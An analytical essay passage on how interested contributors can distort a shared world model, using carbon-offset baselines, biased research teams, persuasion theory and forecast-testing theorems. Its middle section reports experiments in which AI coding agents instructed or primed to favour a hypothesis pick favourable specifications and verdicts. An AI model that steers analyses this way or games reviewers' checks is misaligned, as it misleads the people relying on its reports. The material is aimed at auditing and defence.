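A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere, and companies buy credits to offset their emissions. Forest projects earn credits for trees that people would otherwise have cut down, so the developer needs a baseline, a prediction of how much forest would be lost without the project. Before some deductions, the number of credits is the difference between the baseline loss and the actual loss, multiplied by the carbon in each hectare.

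Suppose the baseline is 1,000 hectares a year, the actual loss is 600 hectares, and each hectare holds the equivalent of 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The project earns 200,000 credits a year. If the developer can justify a baseline of 1,400 hectares, the project earns 400,000 credits without protecting any more forest. Nobody can check the baseline directly, because it describes what would have happened without the project.

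West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, estimated how much deforestation would have occurred without the projects at 26 sites in six countries. For each site, they used the synthetic control method to construct a weighted blend of similar areas without a project, whose deforestation matched the site's before the project began. They used later deforestation in the blend to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by substantially less than they claimed. For 18 projects with enough information, they estimated that about 5.4 million of an expected 89 million credits, or 6%, represented real reductions.

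The Guardian used an earlier version of the study to report that many carbon offsets were worthless. According to the campaign group Third World Network, Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, disputed this and questioned the study's method, although it accepted that there was room for improvement. Its main complaint was that synthetic controls overlook local causes of deforestation. This worry is reasonable, because the method would give a project too little credit if a new road was about to open up its forest and no comparable road threatened the areas in the blend. The method also relies on satellite maps of forest loss, which are less accurate in dry and patchy woodland. But problems like these should make some projects look better than they are and others worse, so they could explain a gap this large only if the errors were heavily skewed in one direction.

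Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that developers knew their baselines were too high. Many baselines projected past deforestation forward. If deforestation then slowed across a whole region, as it did in the Brazilian Amazon after 2004, every such baseline there would be too high. Developers could also profit without misstating anything, by starting projects in places where the official method gave a generous baseline. From the outside, this looks the same as inflating the figures, and reviewers would miss it if they checked each baseline only against the rules.

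In November 2023 Verra published a new method under which, as Third World Network notes, Verra leads and manages the setting of baselines. Developers therefore lose most of their influence over the baseline, although they can still choose where to work. Verra also has some interest in the result, since it charges a fee for each credit it issues. A neutral author of the reservoir's inflow submodel would have a further problem, because the power company owns the gauges.

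### Research teams with opinions

People may steer a model for reasons other than money. The disputed experiment on immigration and support for social programmes involved almost no money. Its 158 researchers stated whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed before their 71 teams began the analysis, in which they estimated 1,253 models.

After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, pro-immigration teams' estimates averaged 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams'. That is about the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates. Five design choices accounted for most of the gap. One was whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by net arrivals per year. The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the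 lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

Other participants scored the research designs from written descriptions, without seeing the results. Moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. So reviewers may be able to detect some steering before they know its direction. Borjas and Breznau mention that the reviewers may instead have simply liked conventional designs. All the teams had started by reproducing a published study that found no effect, and the usual designs tended to confirm that result.

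The adjustment for disciplines matters a great deal. Without it, the averages were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a gap of only 0.033. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl object that the original study never explains why disciplines should have been hiding the effect. They estimated 84 models of their own and found a significant effect in three, all of which kept the original study's main choices. By contrast, Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 variants and found an effect in 88% of them at the more lenient 10% level.

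Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, and nobody assigned the teams their opinions at random. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge both limits and call their evidence exploratory. It is probably best to treat political steering by the human teams as plausible but unproven.

### AI agents with different instructions

Experiments with AI agents avoid the argument over disciplines because the experimenter can assign the opinions. On the immigration data, Miao and colleagues found an average gap of 0.020 between agents with opposing beliefs, which was 72% of the gap they calculated for human teams. But the statistical strength of the gap between agents was nearly nine times that of the gap between human teams.

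The records of the agents' work also show how they reached their results. Models that used flows of immigrants were much more likely to give a positive result, and models that used stocks a negative one. Agents with a pro-immigration belief had 2.2 times the odds of using flows. The gap persisted when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the exact quantity the agents should estimate. A precise definition of q therefore might not stop contributors from steering the estimate.

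*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a contrary result on the same question. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each completed 20 runs that began with the statement that the analyst believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 in both cases. The explicit instruction to favour the hypothesis mainly affected the verdicts. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 before.

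The studies' results may differ less than they appear to. Miao and colleagues compared only the models that the agents chose to report at the end of their search. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* compares averages over all the models that an agent ran, which would dilute any effect of choosing the best one. The studies also used different agents. For a world model, the chosen estimate is what matters, because a contributor submits one q, not the average of all those it tried.

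Explicit encouragement to find support for a hypothesis seems to affect AI agents' analyses more than an opinion about its plausibility. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more TV news hold more consistent political views. The five sets of instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 percentage points on the TV question and 66 on the programming question. It differed only modestly between agents told only that the hypothesis was plausible and those told only that it was implausible.

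An AI auditor then read the full record of each run, including the code. It rejected 57% of the runs under the most aggressive instructions, compared with 23% under neutral ones. The gap in conclusions shrank but did not disappear. The auditor caught more than the reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study, probably because they saw only summaries. An auditor would lose this advantage if a power company submitted a finished inflow model without the record of how it was developed.

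Agents also disagree when nobody asks them to favour a particular answer. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about a stock market fund. On one hypothesis, whether an agent measured trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. AI models from the same family tended to make the same choices, so a contributor could get a preferred answer by choosing a suitable model, even with neutral instructions.

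Written reviews from other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. Reading the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but mostly because the agents imitated them. Imitation is a poor basis for agreement on a world model. A contributor who got its own submodel accepted early as a good example could influence all later submodels.

AI has made it very cheap to find a favourable specification. The human study that Gao and Xiao copied took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work, while Gao and Xiao's 150 agents took 25 hours and cost $1,558. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, each candidate model cost less than two cents. If one in fifty defensible inflow models gives a q of 2% or less, the power company can expect to find one for about 80 cents. Many analysts already have the tools. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists regularly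 used coding agents.

Not every agent searches this way. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling result in a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis however the result looked. But a contributor who wants a particular answer can pick an agent that searches this way.

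Auditors also benefit from how easily agents can produce models. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among all the defensible analyses of the same data. To calculate it, an auditor has agents with opposing and neutral beliefs produce many models, removes those with major errors, and doubles the share of the rest that are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. If 20 out of 1,000 defensible inflow models put q at 2% or less, the company's submission has an m-value of 0.04.

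The collection for the immigration question contained 4,392 models and cost about $100. Of the analyses the human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. Random choice from the collection would give about 5%. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. But Gao and Xiao found that agents explore a narrower range of methods than people do, so an expert with an unusual but sound approach could also look extreme. And an auditor needs the company's data to build the collection.

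### How closely these settings resemble a shared world model

| Setting | What the supplier gains | Who has a reason to object | When events can contradict the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | Lower capital requirement | Supervisors | After a year or more |
| Bank trading | Lower capital requirement | Supervisors | Every trading day |
| Forest baselines | More credits to sell | Few parties, since buyers want cheap credits | Never directly |
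| Research teams | Support for their views | Teams with other views | Never directly |
| Reservoir model | A more profitable certified policy | Town, farmers and river agency | About once in 25 years |

Banks' incentives are the closest to the power company's. Banks know the formula that will use their figures, and other people bear much of the loss if the figures are too low. The trading study is the most worrying of the three for a world model, because banks underreported even though their figures were tested every day and the penalty followed within a year. A company whose q gets a real test once in 25 years has less to fear. But a bank's model determines only that bank's capital requirement, and no rival checks it for mistakes, whereas the town would check the company's submodel closely. The bank studies can't show whether such scrutiny would keep the company honest or just lead both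 sides to exaggerate, because nobody submits a higher estimate of a bank's risk to get its capital requirement raised.

Forest baselines resemble the part of a world model that describes policies nobody has tried. If the planner certifies medium water, the parties will never find out how often high water would have flooded the town, just as nobody sees what would have happened to the forest without the project. But in the carbon market, buyers and sellers both benefit from generous baselines and no opponent has money at stake, so the errors may be larger than at a reservoir where a town downstream would object to them.

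The research teams most resemble contributors at the drafting stage, since they held opposing opinions, worked from one set of data and had a great deal of freedom in how to model it. No decision depended on their work, though, and a party with £3 million a year at stake would presumably try harder to get the result it wanted. The AI experiments suggest what such a party could achieve by instructing an AI, but they don't measure how often contributors would give such instructions, because the experimenters wrote them in every case.

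## Can a misleading model fit the data as well as the true one?

Reviewers can check how well a submodel explains past data, even if they don't know why a contributor chose it. A false submodel can pass this check, and can even do better than the true one, because the contributor can fit it to data they have already seen.

### A false model that fits better

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, offer a theory of how this works. The persuader and the audience have the same data, and nobody falsifies or hides any of it. The persuader only proposes a way to interpret it, in the form of a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the data under each possible state of the world. The audience already has a model of its own, and it switches to the new one if

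Pr(h | new model) ≥ Pr(h | current model),

where h is the data. To get the probability of the data under a model m, the audience averages over the possible states ω, using its prior belief μ₀(ω) in each state as the weight:

Pr(h | m) = Σ μ₀(ω) × π_m(h | ω).

Here π_m is the model's likelihood function. Once the audience has picked a model, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The unknown state at the reservoir is q, the yearly chance of an extreme inflow. Suppose the parties start with an estimate of 4% and give it as much weight as 25 years of records (the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 24). After n years with k extreme inflows, their estimate becomes (1 + k)/(25 + n). The river has 50 years of records, with extreme inflows in years 12 and 25, and the true value of q was 4% throughout. The power company proposes that a new forest upstream changed the river after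 year 25. If so, only the last 25 years, which had no extreme inflows, are relevant to the future.

| Model | Probability of this exact record | Estimate of q | Certified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| q never changed (true) | 0.0123% | 4% | Medium |
| q changed after year 25 (company's) | 0.0213% | 2% | High |

The company's model makes the record 1.7 times as probable as the true model does. Reviewers who follow the adoption rule therefore accept the company's model, and the planner certifies high water.

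The company doesn't need much luck to get a record like this. If q is always 4%, there is a 23% chance that a 50-year record has at least one extreme inflow in the first half and none in the second. For every such record, the company's model fits better than the true model and gives a q of 2%. With other records, the company could look for a different model.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the chance of success never changed gives the next company a 57% chance. A persuader can raise that estimate to 80% by saying that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, and this model fits the track record five times as well.

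Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that more data limit a persuader when everyone interprets them in the same way, but help the persuader when they are open to interpretation, because a longer history contains more points at which something could have changed. Another 50 years of inflow records would therefore determine q only if the parties agreed that the river had stayed the same.

### The trade-off between fit and movement

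A persuader can't make an audience believe just anything, because a model that moves beliefs a long way can't also fit the data very well. This follows from Bayes' rule, which can be written as

new belief in ω / old belief in ω = π_m(h | ω) / Pr(h | m).

The numerator on the right-hand side is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. If a model multiplies the belief in some state by four, Pr(h | m) can be at most a quarter. In general, the best fit a model can achieve is 1 divided by the largest factor by which it multiplies the belief in any state.

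Suppose the town thinks there is a 20% chance that the river is mild, and its current model gives the latest readings a probability of 40%. The company wants to raise the 20% to 80%. A model that raises it by a factor of four can give the readings a probability of at most 25%, which is below 40%, so the town will keep its own model. The company can raise the town's estimate by a factor of at most 2.5, to 50%.

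This limit is much weaker when the data are detailed, because even the true model gives any exact sequence of events a low probability. Under the true model, the 50-year record above has a probability of about 1 in 8,100, so the company could in principle multiply the town's belief in some value of q by up to 8,100. In practice it cannot, because hydrologists will not consider most of the models that would do this. In the entrepreneur example, a persuader can raise the forecast to 99% if the investor will consider any model.

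### Why competition may not help

The town may not be able to expose the company's model by proposing another, because the adoption rule favors the model that fits the data best, and the models that fit best are those that move beliefs least. If the town proposes a model that raises the estimate of q, the company can answer with one that moves it less and fits better, and the town can do the same to the company. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when two persuaders want to move beliefs in opposite directions, and the audience will consider any model, the only stable outcome is that the audience keeps its prior beliefs. The winning model implies that the data were bound to turn out as they did, whatever the state of the world.

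For example, suppose the river had six extreme inflows in 50 years. An honest analysis would raise the estimate of q from 4% to 9.3%, and the planner would certify low water. But if somebody attributes each of the six to a special cause, such as a landslide or a failed culvert, the record is no longer evidence about q. The estimate stays at 4% and the planner certifies medium water, which would flood the town in about 1.9% of years. If reviewers are willing to consider only some of these stories, competition moves their beliefs part of the way back to their priors.

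Honest contributors also face pressure to overfit. In the entrepreneur example, an ally of the investor could argue for the correct forecast with a false model that fits the history 29 times better than the true one. The persuader could then raise the forecast to only 76%, compared with 99% if the ally defended the true model. A river agency would be at a similar disadvantage if it admitted that some of the variation in its records was chance.

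A jointly authored model is harder to distort when several reviewers all see the same submission. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, a broker wants to sell a fund to two investors. One thinks there is a 20% chance that the fund is good, the other thinks 40%, and each will buy at 50%. The broker could persuade either of them with a model made for that investor, but no single model persuades both. The more optimistic investor already has a model that fits well, so any replacement has to fit even better, and such a model moves beliefs too little to persuade the other investor. With a public version-control system, the company would also have to persuade everyone with the same model, unless it could offer each party a different explanation in private.

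### Leaving variables out

The company's story about the forest works because 50 years is a short record for such rare events. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, show that a contributor can mislead reviewers even when the reviewers have unlimited data. In their theory, a sender chooses which variables to reveal and proposes a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. The receiver sees the distribution of the revealed variables without sampling error. The diagram must imply the same pattern of dependence and independence between those variables as the data show.

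A naive receiver accepts any consistent diagram. If two variables are correlated, the sender can reveal both and claim that one causes the other. A sophisticated receiver accepts the claim only if every consistent diagram for the revealed variables shows that causal link, so a correlation alone isn't enough.

Suppose releasing water shortly before a storm has no effect on the chance of a flood at high water, but the company says it halves that chance, which would be enough to get high water certified. Operators release water more often before broad winter storms than before cloudbursts, because winter storms are easier to forecast. Winter storms also cause fewer floods. The company leaves the type of storm out of its submodel.

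A sophisticated reviewer would reject the bare correlation between releases and floods as proof of causation. But the company can add a third variable, the tide at the river's mouth, which also affects flooding. Tides and releases are unrelated overall, but they are related among the storms that flooded the town. This is because a flood despite an early release is more likely to have come at high tide. With only these three variables, the only causal diagram consistent with the data has arrows from both releases and tides to floods. The reviewer therefore concludes that releases affect flooding, even though every figure the company supplied is accurate. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's own example, a business school uses data on work experience to convince an employee that an MBA raises pay, when ability and social skills really explain both.

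Correcting the mistake is much harder than introducing it, because the town has to reveal every common cause, while the company needed only one extra variable. If the town reveals the type of storm but a second common cause, such as the season, stays hidden, releases and floods are still correlated and the false arrow remains.

A sender can do only so much by leaving variables out. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that a sophisticated receiver will never believe that an effect causes its own cause. The sender also cannot hide a direct link between two variables that are both in the submodel, or invent a link between two uncorrelated variables. So when a submodel leaves variables out, reviewers should worry more about the arrows it contains than about arrows missing between its variables.

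Unlike a good hydrologist, the sophisticated receiver looks only for diagrams that connect the revealed variables, and never considers that something hidden might affect two of them. A reviewer who allowed for hidden common causes would use the tide data to conclude only that floods don't cause releases, and would ask what else differs between storms with and without a release.

### An experiment with advisers and investors

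Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory on 1,620 people recruited online. Most of them played in pairs, an investor and an adviser, who both saw ten years of a company's successes and failures. They knew the company had changed its CEO once in that time, but not when. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current CEO, and a more accurate estimate raised the investor's chance of a £3.75 bonus. The adviser sent the investor a complete model, giving the year of the change and the chances of success before and after it. A third of the advisers did best if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew this, but not which kind of adviser they had.

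In one version, with 360 participants, the advisers knew the true model. Investors whose advisers wanted a high estimate gave estimates 5.1 percentage points higher than investors with unbiased advisers, and those whose advisers wanted a low one gave estimates 6.4 points lower. In another version, also with 360 participants, the advisers knew no more than the investors, yet the effects were nearly as large, at 4.0 and 5.6 points. The second result is more striking because a fully rational investor would have had no reason to listen to a possibly biased adviser who had no extra information.

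The advisers adjusted the rest of the model to support their claims, much as the company did with its forest. In the version where advisers knew no more than the investors, those who wanted a high estimate put the current chance of success 12.5 points higher than unbiased advisers did, and the earlier chance 5.4 points lower, which made the change of chief executive look more important. When investors had to choose between an adviser's model and the true one without knowing which was which, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time, though some of those advisers had no reason to mislead them.

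Barron and Fries also had a computer send a rival model, and varied how well it fitted while keeping its estimate of the current chance of success the same. Investors were 7.8 points less likely to choose the human adviser's model when the rival fitted well. Fit therefore affects what people believe, but investors often chose the model that fitted worse, so the effect is less sharp than the adoption rule implies. Biased advisers also made somewhat more moderate claims when the rival fitted well. Competition helped somewhat, but the rival always gave the true chance of success, which a company at the reservoir would have no reason to do.

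Three more groups of 180 tested ways to protect investors from advisers who knew the truth. Without protection, investors with biased advisers missed the true value by an average of 15.3 points.

| Protection | Change in average error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Investor knows what the adviser gains from | −0.7 | −2.7 to 1.2 |
| Investor forms a model before hearing the adviser's | +0.5 | −1.4 to 2.3 |
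| Adviser cannot see the company's record | −0.1 | −1.6 to 1.3 |

None of them clearly helped the average investor, although the results don't rule out a small benefit. Disclosure made investors more sceptical and reduced the extra error from a lie by about 4 points. But about 30% of the biased advisers' messages were true, and investors seem to have become more sceptical of those too. At the reservoir, everyone already knows what the company stands to gain, so disclosure would add little. Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, registered a follow-up that tests disclosure and prior beliefs when advisers have no extra information.

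The investors were members of the public who had a few minutes for each decision, and professional reviewers would probably notice more. But calculating fit more accurately would not protect them, because the company's model fits the data better than the true model does.

### Reviewers who build their own models

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the audience can judge models but can't come up with new ones. This fits many investors and jurors, but not a river agency with its own hydrologists and AI agents. The agency could fit a model for each of the 49 years after which the river might have changed. Only the company's model gives a q of 2% or less. If the agency weights all 49 by how well they fit, it estimates q at 3.2% and the planner certifies medium water. The combined model makes the record only 1.1 times as probable as the true model does, so most of the company's advantage came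 from picking the year after seeing the data. If the reviewers had thought beforehand that one river in five changes like this, they would now put the chance that this one did at about 22%. The m-value that Miao and colleagues propose applies a similar idea to a much wider range of models.

Reviewers can also average the competing models instead of choosing one. If they average only the company's model and the true one, weighted by fit, they estimate q at about 2.7%, and medium water is again the certified policy. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that averaging is not always safer. An audience whose current model fits the data perfectly would reject every worse-fitting rival if it had to choose one model, but would give each rival some weight in an average.

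Under the worst-case rule, the company gains nothing by adding a milder model, so it has to get the true model removed. A slightly better fit is a weak argument for removing a model that also explains the data reasonably well.

The most direct remedy is to require models before the data arrive, so that nobody can choose the year of the change to fit the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect that testing a model on data its author hasn't seen would reduce misleading persuasion but not eliminate it. Their example is the business book *Good to Great*, which picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, and argued that they had made a lasting leap. At the time, a model in which the companies had changed explained their returns eight times as well as one in which they hadn't. After nearly 20 more years of data, it explained them 25% less well. Such a correction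 would take much longer for the reservoir, and a company that owns the gauges may already have seen any old records that the reviewers hold back.

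## What can checks against data detect?

Suppose the parties at the reservoir have 50 years of inflow records with two extreme inflows, and agree that q was constant throughout. For any submitted q, the probability of this exact record is q²(1 − q)^48. Reviewers can divide this probability by its value at the honest q of 4% to see how much worse the submitted q fits the data.

| Submitted q | Certified policy | Probability of the record, relative to 4% | Average years of data for ten-to-one odds against it |
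|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (company) | High | 0.67 | 290 |
| 10% (town) | Low | 0.28 | 91 |
| 25% | None | 0.0003 | 14 |

Reviewers can safely reject 25%, because the record is about 3,600 times as probable under 4% as under 25%. But nobody has much reason to submit 25%, since it leaves the AI system off. The company benefits from submitting 2% and the town from submitting 10%, and both figures explain the record fairly well. If the true value of q is 4%, there is a 40% chance that 50 years bring at most one extreme inflow, and any such record fits the company's 2% better than the true 4%.

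The last column comes from a standard formula. If the true value is q₀, each year of data adds on average

D = q₀ ln(q₀/q) + (1 − q₀) ln((1 − q₀)/(1 − q))

to the natural logarithm of the odds against a false q. For the company's 2%, D is 0.0079. Ten-to-one odds have a logarithm of 2.3, so reviewers need about 290 years. Halving a distortion roughly quadruples the time. If the honest value were 2.1% and the company reported 2%, which is enough to get high water certified, reviewers would need about 90,000 years.

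### What no past record can test

Some parameters remain untested however long the records are. Suppose the operators have always kept the water at medium. The true chance that an extreme inflow floods the town at high water is 0.5, but the company enters 0.25, which is just low enough for high water to pass. The past record is equally probable with either figure, because it contains no year at high water. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a scale model or dams on other rivers, and someone has to judge how closely those resemble this reservoir, which the company would also have views on.

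If the planner certifies high water, the parties start collecting the missing data, but they need about 16 extreme inflows to reach ten-to-one odds against 0.25, which takes about 400 years. An error in the cautious direction may last even longer. If the town enters 0.3 instead of 0.2 for the flood chance at medium water, medium fails, the planner certifies low, and the parties stop learning about medium water.

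Wrong values for two parameters can also cancel out. Suppose the town's flood archive goes back centuries, to long before anyone installed gauges. With the water at medium, the town floods in 0.8% of years, which is the honest q of 4% times a flood chance of 0.2. The company submits a q of 2% and a flood chance of 0.4. These also multiply to 0.8%, so the archive can't provide evidence against the company's values, however long it is. The company leaves the flood chance at high water at 0.5, so its lower q reduces the yearly risk there from 2% to 1%, and high water passes.

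Only inflow records can distinguish these two versions, and the company owns the gauges. Reviewers can at least search for such combinations of parameters before they accept a submodel. They would vary several parameters together and check whether any change that leaves the predictions for past data unchanged would alter the certified policy.

### Why an ignorant forecaster can pass

Economists have studied how much a better test could help. In their usual set-up, a forecaster claims to know the probabilities behind a series of events, and a tester judges the claim from forecasts and outcomes. One common test is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way to pass this test without knowing anything about the weather, as Pomatto recounts in *Testable forecasts*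 (2021). The forecaster chooses forecasts partly at random, using a method that works whatever the weather.

Sandroni proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003) that the problem is much more general. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of periods, and anyone who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing about the true probabilities can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, on every possible sequence of outcomes, by drawing forecasts at random from a suitable distribution.

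The proof treats the test as a game in which an imaginary opponent decides how the river behaves and the forecaster wins by passing. A forecaster who knew the opponent's choice could announce the true probabilities and win with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the opponent picks between several rivers at random, because a random choice of river is just another set of probabilities that the forecaster could announce. Sandroni then uses a minimax theorem by the mathematician Ky Fan, which implies that knowing the opponent's choice gives no advantage in such a game if the forecaster can randomise. So a single randomised strategy must do just as well against every river. Similarly, someone guessing which side of a hidden coin is up can be sure of winning at least half the time on average if they know how often the hider chooses heads, but guessing at random gives the same guarantee.

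Pomatto gives an example of how easy cheating can be. A tester has a benchmark model of the river and passes anyone whose own model gives the actual record a higher probability than the benchmark does. Without studying the river, the company copies the benchmark, picks one of the 2^50 possible 50-year records at random, and spreads all of that record's probability over the others. Every other record is now slightly more probable than under the benchmark, so the company fails only if the river produces the record it picked, which has a chance of about one in a quadrillion. The tester could require the actual record to be ten times as probable as under the benchmark, but then a real expert whose honest model was close to the benchmark would fail.

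Sandroni's theorem covers tests that use only the forecasts made as events unfold. With a world model, an auditor can also check what it predicts after a drought that never happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that there are tests ignorant experts can't pass, but that these tests must use predictions of this kind. They constructed one in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009).

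However, the tester may have to wait indefinitely to reject an ignorant expert's theory. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), Olszewski and Sandroni let the tester see a complete theory and use any test that rarely rejects a true theory. They proved that, for any period, such as a thousand years, an ignorant expert can still choose a theory at random in such a way that it will probably survive that long, whatever happens.

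These theorems imply that passing a test doesn't prove knowledge, but they don't imply that a contributor can pass any test with the figure it prefers. They are about a forecaster who knows nothing and wants to look knowledgeable, whereas the power company knows its river well and wants high water. To be sure of passing an arbitrary test, the company would have to announce whatever the randomised strategy produced, which might not be its preferred q of 2%.

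### Ways around the impossibility

A tester can do better by accepting fewer theories. Suppose everyone knows that q is either 2% or 10%. After 90 years, the tester could pass contributors who had said 2% if there were at most four extreme inflows, and those who had said 10% if there were five or more. A contributor who knew q would fail less than 5% of the time. One who didn't would have to guess, and Olszewski and Sandroni show that in a case like this no random strategy can guarantee much more than an even chance of passing.

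This protection disappears if contributors may also submit mixtures. An ignorant contributor could claim that a coin toss had settled whether the river was a 2% river or a 10% river. The tester must pass a true claim at least 95% of the time, so this claim can fail at most 10% of the time on either river, because a higher rate on one would bring the average across the two above 5%. The ignorant contributor therefore passes at least 90% of the time, whichever river it is.

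Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem applies to any set of theories that is convex and compact, which roughly means that the set contains all mixtures of its members and includes its boundary. Including mixtures in a credal set can therefore make the contributors much harder to test, even though it doesn't change a certificate's worst case.

Pomatto worked out exactly which sets of theories allow effective testing. An observer with only vague beliefs about which theory in a set is right can average the theories' predictions. Testing works if and only if some such observer's average is very different from the predictions of every theory in the set. The tester can then pass a contributor if the record is more probable under the contributor's theory than under that average. Pomatto also proved that, for any amount of data and any tolerated risk of rejecting a real expert, some test based on such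 a comparison is at least as hard to game as any other.

At the reservoir, this would work in principle if every contributor had to submit a single constant q. An observer who considers every q from 0% to 100% equally likely gives the 50-year record a probability of 0.0016%. The record is 14 times as probable under 4%, about 9.5 times under 2% and 4 times under 10%, so all three beat the observer's prediction and pass, and only 25% fails. If the observer instead starts with an estimate of 4% and gives it as much weight as 25 years of records, the town's 10% also fails, but the company's 2% still passes.

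Restricting which theories are allowed can exclude the true one. If a new forest really has changed the river, a rule that q must be constant excludes the theory of an honest hydrologist who noticed the change. Some natural restrictions also don't make testing possible. For instance, some economists take one reference model and consider every model within a set statistical distance of it. Pomatto proved that no test works for such a set, because an average of models close to the reference is also close to it. Testing also fails when theories disagree only about the first event in the series, which is a problem for checking predictions about one-off catastrophes.

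Other schemes relax different assumptions. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which the expert names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Ignorant experts can't game this test if the theories are of the kinds that statisticians normally use. But an honest hydrologist estimating a q of 4% to within one percentage point would have to name a date about 1,500 years away. The economist Colin Stewart shows that testing is also possible if the tester starts with beliefs about the process and accepts a small chance, according to those beliefs, of failing a real expert. The reservoir's parties would first have to agree on those beliefs, and they would probably disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about q.

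Comparing rival forecasters is more promising. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) consider two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies the probabilities they gave to what happened, then picks the forecaster with the higher product. This identifies the informed forecaster within a fixed time, unless the two make almost the same forecasts in nearly every period. A pretender tested alone can announce a mixture of possible rivers, which the tester has to accept as another possible truth. An informed rival knows which river it is and can be expected to forecast better than the mixture.

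Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test based on a similar idea. They look at all the periods in which one forecaster gave, say, a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the disagreement continues, at least one of them eventually fails the test. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes regardless of what the others forecast.

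In the reservoir example, "eventually" still means about 290 years if the agency forecasts 4% and the company 2%. Both methods are also vulnerable to collusion. Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one of the forecasters is informed, and Feinberg and Stewart note that false experts who coordinate their random choices can act as a single forecaster and defeat the test. A company could do much the same by submitting a second model through a consultancy.

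A pretender may also lack the computing power to pass a test. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a test in which the tester reads the outcomes as a number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails if the factors are correct and the forecaster had given them a very low probability. Someone who knows the true probabilities seldom fails, because improbable things seldom happen. But an ignorant forecaster who could always pass would be able to factor any large number, and much of modern encryption relies on that being impractical. Passing another of their tests without knowing the probabilities would require even harder computations. However, outcomes such as floods don't encode numbers and their prime factors, and the trick in Pomatto's example takes hardly any computing. A tester therefore can't rely on a pretender lacking computing power unless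 the test is specially designed to demand it.

### Procedures for reviewers

Reviewers can require contributors to commit to a submodel before new data arrive, and the version-control system in Dalrymple's scheme would presumably record the dates. This requirement rules out stories fitted to a known record, like the company's story about the forest, but the company could still commit to 2% and wait. If the true q is 4%, there is a 74% chance of at most one extreme inflow in the next 25 years.

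Reviewers who can't wait for new data can hold back some of the old data. Suppose contributors see 25 years of records and the river agency keeps another 25 secret. If a contributor tries a hundred models on the visible years and keeps the most convenient one, that model may well do badly on the hidden years, because chance patterns rarely repeat. But there is a 36% chance that the hidden years contain no extreme inflow, in which case they favour 2% over 4% by 1.7 to 1.

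Keeping the test secret helps because the ignorant expert in the theorems has to anticipate it. Olszewski and Sandroni give a two-period example in which an expert who anticipates the test can get almost a 37.5% chance of passing, while one who doesn't may get no more than 25%. The agency would also have to limit the number of attempts. If a bad submodel has a 10% chance of passing, someone who submits 20 unrelated ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

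Reviewers can learn more by checking several rivers together, because one river provides so little information. Suppose the company supplies q for 20 rivers where the true value is 4%, and it reports 2% for all of them. If extreme inflows come independently, reviewers need about 15 years to reach ten-to-one odds against the company's figures, instead of 290 years with one river. Neighbouring rivers often flood in the same storm, so the wait would be longer. Reviewers can also compare contributors with one another without waiting for any floods, as researchers did with banks' estimates for the same loan. This comparison would probably miss a company that distorted its figure for one valuable river and was honest about the rest, or several contributors with the same bias.

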